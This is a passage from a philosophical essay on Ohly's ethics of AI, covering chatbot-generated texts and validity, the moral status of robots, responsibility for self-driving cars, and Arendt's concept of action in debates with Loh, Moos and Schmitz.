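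A chatbot raises no such claim, because it does not mean what it puts into words. It can produce reasons without end, but nobody can convince it, and it cannot fall silent out of agreement. The user can only break off the conversation. A developer could easily make a chatbot stop once the user is satisfied, but this would not refute Ohly's point, because the chatbot would still not have agreed.

Ohly accepts that generated texts can still have value. A student who asks whether she can claim housing benefit may get the same correct answer from an adviser and from a chatbot. In both cases the answer is valid because she and others can check it against the regulation, regardless of how it was produced. If someone formed the same sentence by chance in a word puzzle, it would not entitle anyone to money, and neither do the states of the adviser's brain.

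Ohly can therefore partly agree with Roland Barthes, who declared the author dead and gave the reader authority over a text's meaning, and with Michel Foucault, who regarded the author as a device for restricting what people may say. But Ohly insists that validity remains even without an author. Readers of a generated text know, or could know, that nobody is claiming anything, yet they cannot help reading it as a claim.

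He answers this paradox by appealing to trust among readers. If a lecturer and her students discuss a generated essay and trust one another to take it seriously, they can establish something valid together, which they afterwards locate in the text. If a student discusses a text only with a chatbot, no validity arises, even if a human wrote the text. She can trust the chatbot only as she trusts a dishwasher, because it can't trust her.

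This works for the sentence about the bicycle, because the widow can ask the neighbour. If he remembers the rain, the sentence is valid whoever or whatever wrote it. It doesn't work for "I miss him", because no group of readers can make that true by checking it together. Habermas distinguishes a speaker's claim to truth from the claim to be sincere, and Ohly's examples of housing benefit and seminar papers mostly concern truth, whereas a letter of condolence depends almost entirely on sincerity.

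How the letter reached the widow therefore matters a great deal. Her nephew may have asked the chatbot for a draft, found in it what he had been unable to say, and signed it. He can mean every word, just as people can mean the verse on a printed card. But if an undertaker's software sent the letter and no one read it, then nobody misses her husband in the way the letter led her to believe. She may have cried over it, and her crying was real. When she finds out, she will probably put the letter away, even though its wording is the same.

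At the end of his chapter, Ohly comes close to such a case with the example of a student who emails her lecturer about an idea from a lecture and gets a rambling, noncommittal reply. She wonders whether the two of them are concerned with the same thing at all. Ohly concedes that talk of the author's death seems to reach a limit here, and that people need human beings they can trust to look with them for what is valid.

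Ohly makes this argument without the terms lived body, situation or encorporation, so the following comparison is a reconstruction. In Schmitz's terms, the student doubts whether she and the lecturer share a situation. The widow's first reading resembles the woman's response to the ball, because the letter's rhythm and images can seize her although there is nothing on the other side for her to seize. But Schmitz describes how people are gripped bodily, whereas Ohly describes a demand on readers to find out whether something holds. Readers can face that demand without being gripped, as nearly everyone does with a tax form.

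### Speaking from nowhere

In the title of his contribution to the 2022 volume *Begegnungen mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Lukas Nehlsen asks whether people who use a chatbot are "chatting with nowhere". His contribution discusses the lived body as expression. In the introduction, the volume's editors, Schnell and Nehlsen, distinguish encountering someone, which means speaking *with* them, from attributing properties such as consciousness to them, which means speaking *about* them. They hold that attribution presupposes encounter. They do not assume that meeting an AI is equal to meeting a human being, but they think that an AI in conversation is no longer clearly an "it" and at least lays claim to being a "you".

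The idea of the lived body as expression leads to an objection to Ohly, which is also a reconstruction. When a friend says "I'm so sorry" and his voice gives way, the widow hears the grief itself in his voice, not a report of it. He speaks from a particular place, as someone for whom this death has changed something, and the chatbot has no such place to speak from. Ohly explains well why the letter moved the widow before she knew its origin, but his emphasis on readers makes it harder to explain why she puts it away afterwards. If language is bodily expression, she puts it away because there was never anything for the letter to express.

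Ohly has a fair answer to this objection, though. A letter on paper hides its writer's body even when a person wrote it, and the widow could not have told from the wording that no one was grieving. Readers assume a lived body behind a text but do not perceive it. The objection is about what the widow was entitled to expect from the letter, so it does not undermine Ohly's description of how she read it.

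Other phenomenologists focus more on how users encounter the machine than on what is missing behind the text. In *ChatGPT als Quasi-Anderer*, a short piece in a journal issue on the phenomenology of AI-generated texts, Weydner-Volkmann and Gerlek (2025) describe ChatGPT as a "quasi-other". The term comes from the American philosopher Don Ihde, who classified the ways people relate to technology. People look through glasses and read thermometers, but they can encounter a robot or a computer game as something like another being, which Ihde calls an alterity relation. The prefix "quasi" distinguishes the machine from a person without treating it as a mere tool.

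In a longer article, *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment* (2025), Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann show how ChatGPT's interface fits into habits that people have already formed in digital communication with one another. A user types a message and the reply appears below it, much as a friend's reply would. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann call the resulting pattern of use "machinic embodiment stability". A stability is one of several possible settled ways in which a technology can become part of people's lives.

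They consider the interface, which Ohly's analysis of texts largely leaves out. Suppose the widow cannot sleep and writes to a chatbot about her husband. Its answers appear in the same sort of window as her sister's messages, respond to what she has just written, and end with a question. If she read identical sentences in a printed leaflet for the bereaved, they would still make sense to her, as Ohly would predict, but she would have much less of a sense that they were addressed to her. Researchers could test this by showing people the same replies in a chat window and in a leaflet.

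The widow's nightly exchange with the chatbot is probably as close as a machine without a body comes to mutual encorporation, since the two appear to take turns leading it. The exchange might even become part of a lasting situation if the chatbot keeps a record and mentions her husband again on the anniversary of his death. The widow's sister shares her situation even if she forgets the date, because she has lost a brother-in-law and has to find her own way of living with that. The chatbot would share it only if the death concerned the chatbot too, and a message on the anniversary is not evidence that it does.

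## What follows for the treatment and use of machines?

If Ohly is right about chatbots, the widow is not being rude to anyone when she closes the chat window in the middle of a reply. Whether people owe machines anything is a question about moral status. A being has moral status if people owe it something for its own sake. A neighbour's car has none, because anyone who scratches it wrongs only the neighbour.

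### What people owe a robot

According to the publisher's description of *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, Ohly aims to determine the moral status of robots and AI, and so to give applied ethics a foundation for dealing with autonomous machines. He concludes from his account of encounters that robots lack the status of a human being because they do not meet the criteria of shame and learning.

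This verdict is only a comparison with human beings. A dog lacks the status of a human being too, and people still owe it food and protection from pain. To conclude that people owe robots nothing, Ohly also has to rule out a lesser status for machines. The titles of two earlier essays suggest that he would not treat status as a matter of degree. In 2014 he published a critique of "for its own sake" as a category of ethical justification, and in 2018 he argued for a "categorial" use of the concept of status. If he has moral status in mind there, a robot could not come closer to it with more sensors or a better memory. This is a reconstruction, but it would explain why he thinks nobody can replicate the criteria.

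In *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, Ohly compares a self-service till with a human cashier. Both register the goods and take the money, but the customer and the cashier also recognise each other as free persons, independently of the payment. A customer who never looks up from her phone withholds this recognition from the cashier, which she could not do to a till. Ohly calls AI an instrument of production, not a member of society, because it does not take part in this mutual granting of freedom. One can infer from these premises that people owe a robot nothing for its own sake.

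People may still owe one another some restraint in how they treat machines. Moos retells a father's complaint that his daughter had learned from Amazon's voice assistant that she could get what she wanted by giving orders, and had started ordering her family about as well. The father suggested a children's mode in which the device would respond only to "Alexa, please", for the family's benefit. Kant argued in much the same way that people who are cruel to dogs become harder towards human beings. His argument does not convincingly explain what is wrong with hurting dogs, because it leaves out the dog's pain, but this objection does not apply to robots if they feel nothing.

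In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations and said it was highly uncertain about their moral status. Ohly's verdict leaves little room for such uncertainty. That same month, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argued in an essay on "seemingly conscious AI" that concern for model welfare is premature and dangerous because it would worsen people's delusions about AI and their dependence on it. Ohly, by contrast, denies machines a human status because of what people can and cannot encounter in them.

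### Could relations give a robot moral standing?

Janina Loh, a philosopher of technology, thinks that robots need a place in ethics even if they can never act morally. In *Roboterethik*, an overview of robot ethics, Loh points out that people already ascribe value to landscapes, houses and smartphones. Loh also tentatively proposes "mathenocentrism", named after the Greek word for learning, on which whatever can learn has value in itself. One of Loh's examples is Cog, an experimental robot that pushed a toy car from various sides. After several attempts, Cog pushed the car only from the front or back, which nobody had programmed it to do, because the car did not roll when pushed from the side.

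Loh and Ohly both treat learning as morally important but draw opposite conclusions. By Ohly's criterion, Cog's behaviour improved but nobody learned anything. Mathenocentrism also seems to attribute value in itself to too many things. The machine-learning researcher Felix Voigtlaender explains in the volume edited by Holischka and colleagues that a spam filter can improve each time a user marks a message as junk. Hardly anyone believes that a spam filter has value in itself. Loh would have to say which kinds of learning count, and one obvious answer, that there must be someone who learns, is Ohly's criterion.

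Loh raises a more radical objection in an introduction to robot ethics published in 2019, the same year as Ohly's book. In *Roboterethik*, a 2020 review of that introduction, Bareis explains that Loh distinguishes "exclusive" from "inclusive" approaches. In exclusive approaches, human beings are the standard and decide which other beings have moral value. Inclusive thinkers, among them Donna Haraway, Karen Barad and Loh, reject the sharp division between subjects and objects. They hold that agency and responsibility arise between beings, human and non-human, and are not attributes of any one of them. If moral standing arises in the same way, a robot could have it without an inner life.

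This objection does not fit Ohly well, because he too starts from what happens between people and machines, and he denies that individuality is a property. He disagrees with the relational thinkers about what such relations can establish. Suppose a woman in a care home strokes PARO, the robotic seal, every evening, and a carer throws it into a cupboard while she watches. Ohly can say that the carer wrongs the woman, but a relational ethicist can add that the seal has gained moral standing of its own through its place in her life.

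But if relations give something standing, it should lose that standing when they end. The seal would lose its standing when the woman died, which may be acceptable, but it is unacceptable that a man without friends or visitors would lose some of his. A relational ethicist can answer that every human being has been someone's child and belongs to a society, but then the relations that matter are ones no robot has. Bareis also asks whether people can give up the moral difference between humans and robots without weakening human responsibility.

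### Does the practice degrade anyone?

Moos agrees with Ohly about the status of robots but bases less on it. He acknowledges that he is stipulating that robots are not moral subjects and have no dignity. He thinks the best support for this is phenomenological, namely that people do not treat machines as having dignity in the full sense. In a footnote, he proposes shame as a moral Turing test. If he were ever ashamed before an AI, he would be recognising it as another under whose gaze he lives.

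Ohly thinks machines cannot pass this test, whereas Moos says only that nothing now in development suggests they will. If they did, people would have to include the machines in discussions of such questions. Moos, half joking, adds that Christians should then tell the machines about Jesus Christ and baptise them.

Until then, he asks whether a practice involving machines degrades the people who take part in it. Following Kant, he defines dignity as the claim to respect that belongs to anyone capable of free self-determination. A practice is degrading if it fundamentally contradicts participants' understanding of themselves as such subjects. Good results cannot make up for this, so excellent nursing would not justify a degrading routine. Moos does not demand as much human control as possible, since drivers do not feel degraded when a car switches on its own headlights.

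The test gives definite results where a verdict on the robot's status does not. Moos would object to requiring pedestrians to carry a transmitter so that self-driving cars would detect and protect them, because other road users would then recognise them as persons only if they met a technical condition. He also discusses BILLIE, an on-screen assistant for people with cognitive impairments. Its developers made it emotionally reserved so that users would not become too attached, which Moos thinks may be wise. The chatbot that the widow writes to at night would be the opposite case if its developers had designed it to keep her talking.

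Moos extends dignity to people who cannot reason well. He thinks carers can degrade someone with severe dementia, and that they degrade themselves in doing so. He appeals to a typical uninvolved observer to judge whether a practice is degrading. This avoids relying on individual sensitivities, but the observer may find a robotic seal degrading when the woman who strokes it does not.

### Who answers for a self-driving car?

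Ohly's 2019 article *Was heißt hier autonom?* (roughly, "What does 'autonomous' mean here?") deals with the "moral authorship" of self-driving cars. His later article on Arendt helps to explain what an author is in this sense. Anyone who acts may have to answer the question "Why are you doing this?" After a fatal accident, investigators can read out the car's sensor data and steering commands, but the bereaved family want somebody to answer them. If nobody in the car's software acts or learns, only the people who designed the car, approved it, sold it or sent it onto the road can answer. Ohly's account of encounters implies this, but it does not divide the responsibility among them.

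In the best-known thought experiment, a self-driving car cannot avoid killing either a young family or an elderly man. Moos denies that this is a moral dilemma. On this view, the car decides nothing, because it follows an algorithm that people wrote long before. Its programmers do not choose between particular people, but only change everyone's risk of dying in traffic. They should therefore minimize the number of deaths, whoever the victims are. Moos adds that a person actually in the situation must not weigh lives this way, and cites the German Constitutional Court's ruling on the Aviation Security Act, a law that had allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners.

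For cases where the numbers are equal, Moos considers other ways of reducing risk and credits Ohly's 2019 article with the rule that chance must not decide. The rule is not obvious, since a lottery would give the man and another pedestrian the same chance of survival. One possible reason, reconstructed from Ohly's concern with authorship, is that if a random number generator selected the victim, nobody could tell the family why this person had died. A defender of the lottery would reply that its designers could explain the death by saying that they had refused to rank one life above another.

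Moos disagrees with Ohly about cars that keep learning. He takes Ohly to hold that their driving is completely unpredictable, and objects that engineers set the parameters by which the car improves. Voigtlaender's example of a self-driving car that mistakes a blue lorry for the sky and drives into it supports Ohly to some extent. Its engineers certainly wanted it to avoid lorries, but engineers can set a car's aims and still fail to foresee how it will interpret a particular scene. Moos himself doubts that a traffic system should include cars that each learn separately. Even if people cannot foresee what such a car will do, they still made the decision to let it drive.

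Loh gives the driver a larger role. A standard reaction to every dilemma, built in by the manufacturer, would override the driver's autonomy. Loh therefore proposes that drivers record their moral convictions beforehand, perhaps in a questionnaire, and that the car follow the profile of whoever unlocks it. The manufacturer would be responsible for faultless routine driving and the driver for the moral decisions. Both would belong to a "responsibility network" of everyone involved in traffic, in which people bear responsibility according to their abilities. Loh doesn't think that today's cars can be responsible subjects in this network, so the practical difference from Ohly is small. A pedestrian might reasonably object to having her life depend on a stranger's moral convictions.

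Ohly returned to the subject in a 2022 chapter whose title asks whom the self-driving car should let live. Its subtitle, "Digital Transformations of Ethics", presents the question as part of a change in ethics itself. Schmitz's account of critical moments suggests what that change might be, although Ohly may have something else in mind. A driver who wrenches the wheel round in fright does not deliberate, yet for Schmitz the reaction is her own and open to moral judgement. Her decision takes place in her lived body, within a second, whereas the engineers of a self-driving car have to decide whom it would run over years earlier, at a desk, when they are in no danger.

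### Examinations without students

Ohly is concerned that language models may lead people to stop doing things that only people can do. According to its publisher's description, *Ethik für ChatGPT* (2024) starts from the questions of why students should still take examinations if a language model can stand in for them, and why professors should examine students or write articles if a text generator can supposedly produce knowledge. In this scenario, people hand over their communication to AI and exclude themselves from it. Ohly argues that AI cannot read, understand or communicate, and that even the word "writing" changes its meaning when people use language models. He warns that people endanger their ability to communicate and to form moral judgements when they compete with machines over texts, appearance and voice.

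The description contains this warning but no rules for universities, and the warning does not imply a ban on chatbots. Ohly's reasoning supports treating a student who writes an essay and asks a chatbot to look for gaps in the argument differently from one who submits an essay that the chatbot wrote. The student who wrote her own essay is still telling her lecturer something, whereas the lecturer has nobody to examine if the chatbot wrote it.

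Regular use of chatbots could weaken people's judgement whether or not AI understands anything. People who rely on pocket calculators may get worse at mental arithmetic, and they would do so just as quickly if the calculators understood arithmetic. To find out whether chatbots weaken judgement, researchers would have to follow users over time.

### From the lived body to Arendt

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt distinguishes three basic human activities. Labour keeps people alive, work produces lasting things such as tables, and action takes place directly between people, above all in speech. Ohly first named Arendt in the title of a publication in 2023, in a chapter on the limits of digital making from the standpoint of the theology of creation. He gave a seminar on her ethics in summer 2024 and published the article in *Filozofia* the same year.

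The article reads Arendt from the perspective of a theology of creation. She transfers God's ability to create out of nothing to human beings, who can begin something new. Ohly adds that human beginnings are never absolute, because people begin among others who have already begun. Makers, by contrast, depend on their material and must attend to it. If programming is a kind of making, programmers can produce any number of new things without producing anyone who can begin something new. This is probably the limit that the 2023 title refers to.

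Ohly uses taxes to show what counts as action. Members of parliament act when they negotiate how to distribute the money, but officials do not act when they calculate what each person owes, and software can help them. By this distinction, a language model could work out everyone's tax but could not take part in the vote, even if someone connected it to the voting system.

His main reason is that a model cannot share an opinion. People do not come to share an opinion by privately deciding to join it, because they would already have to agree with it to make that decision. They can give their reasons afterwards, but by then the agreement has already arisen between them. ChatGPT, he says, summarises opposing positions and commits itself to neither. This is weak evidence, since developers can train a model to take sides. Ohly anticipates this objection by mentioning Delphi, a model that gave definite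 moral verdicts, and replies that its preferences came from calculation, not negotiation. His argument therefore depends on the distinction between the two.

The second half of his question is whether language models *should* act politically. Ohly sees the political danger of AI in its dissimilarity to human beings, whereas many ethical worries concern its similarity. AI cannot act, yet it threatens to occupy the space in which people act. Suppose a town council receives four thousand letters against a new bypass, and chatbots wrote most of them. The councillors cannot tell which objections come from residents they could negotiate with, and the letters residents did write get lost among the rest. Ohly fears that if nobody can attribute statements to people, individual rights will lose their social function. The case is different when a resident uses a chatbot to word her own objection better,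 because the councillors can still ask her what she meant.

Cloned voices make the problem worse, because an AI can speak in someone's voice when that person is not speaking. Ohly describes the effect with Husserl's term *epoché*, the suspension of judgement about whether something is real. Listeners know that a human speaker and an AI differ, but in a particular case they may be unable to tell which they are hearing. Speakers can also take advantage of this uncertainty. A minister recorded making a promise, for example, can deny that the voice is hers.

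This argument hardly depends on the lived body. Ohly says speakers hardly notice their mouths unless they are making a promise or something prevents them from speaking. Critics such as Habermas have objected that Arendt's idea of political freedom is detached from the needs of vulnerable, bodily people. Ohly answers that matter is present in action but stays in the background.

Schmitz would probably make the body central again. A woman who stands up at a public meeting for the first time feels her throat tighten, and she has to speak against that narrowness. Her fear is part of what it means for her to take a public stand. Ohly could have used the lived body here to explain what a chatbot lacks when it produces the same speech, but he uses Arendt's concept of action instead. He keeps from his earlier approach only the idea that a person's individuality befalls her and others, which he can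 hold without relying on Schmitz.

The change has advantages. The argument no longer depends on whether anyone blushes in front of a robot, and it applies to chatbots, which have no body that someone could undress in front of. But a newborn child, like a machine, cannot negotiate or share an opinion. Ohly includes the child because, for Arendt, every human being is a beginning. He then needs to explain why a birth is a beginning and switching on a machine is not. He cannot appeal to the ability to act, since the newborn does not yet have it.

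Moos makes a similar distinction using forgiveness, one of Arendt's typical examples of action. He says that when a machine makes a mistake, people try to repair it rather than commend it to God's forgiveness. A driver who kills a pedestrian can ask the family to forgive her, and they may refuse. If a self-driving car kills the pedestrian, the family can forgive or refuse to forgive the people who put it on the road, while engineers repair the car.
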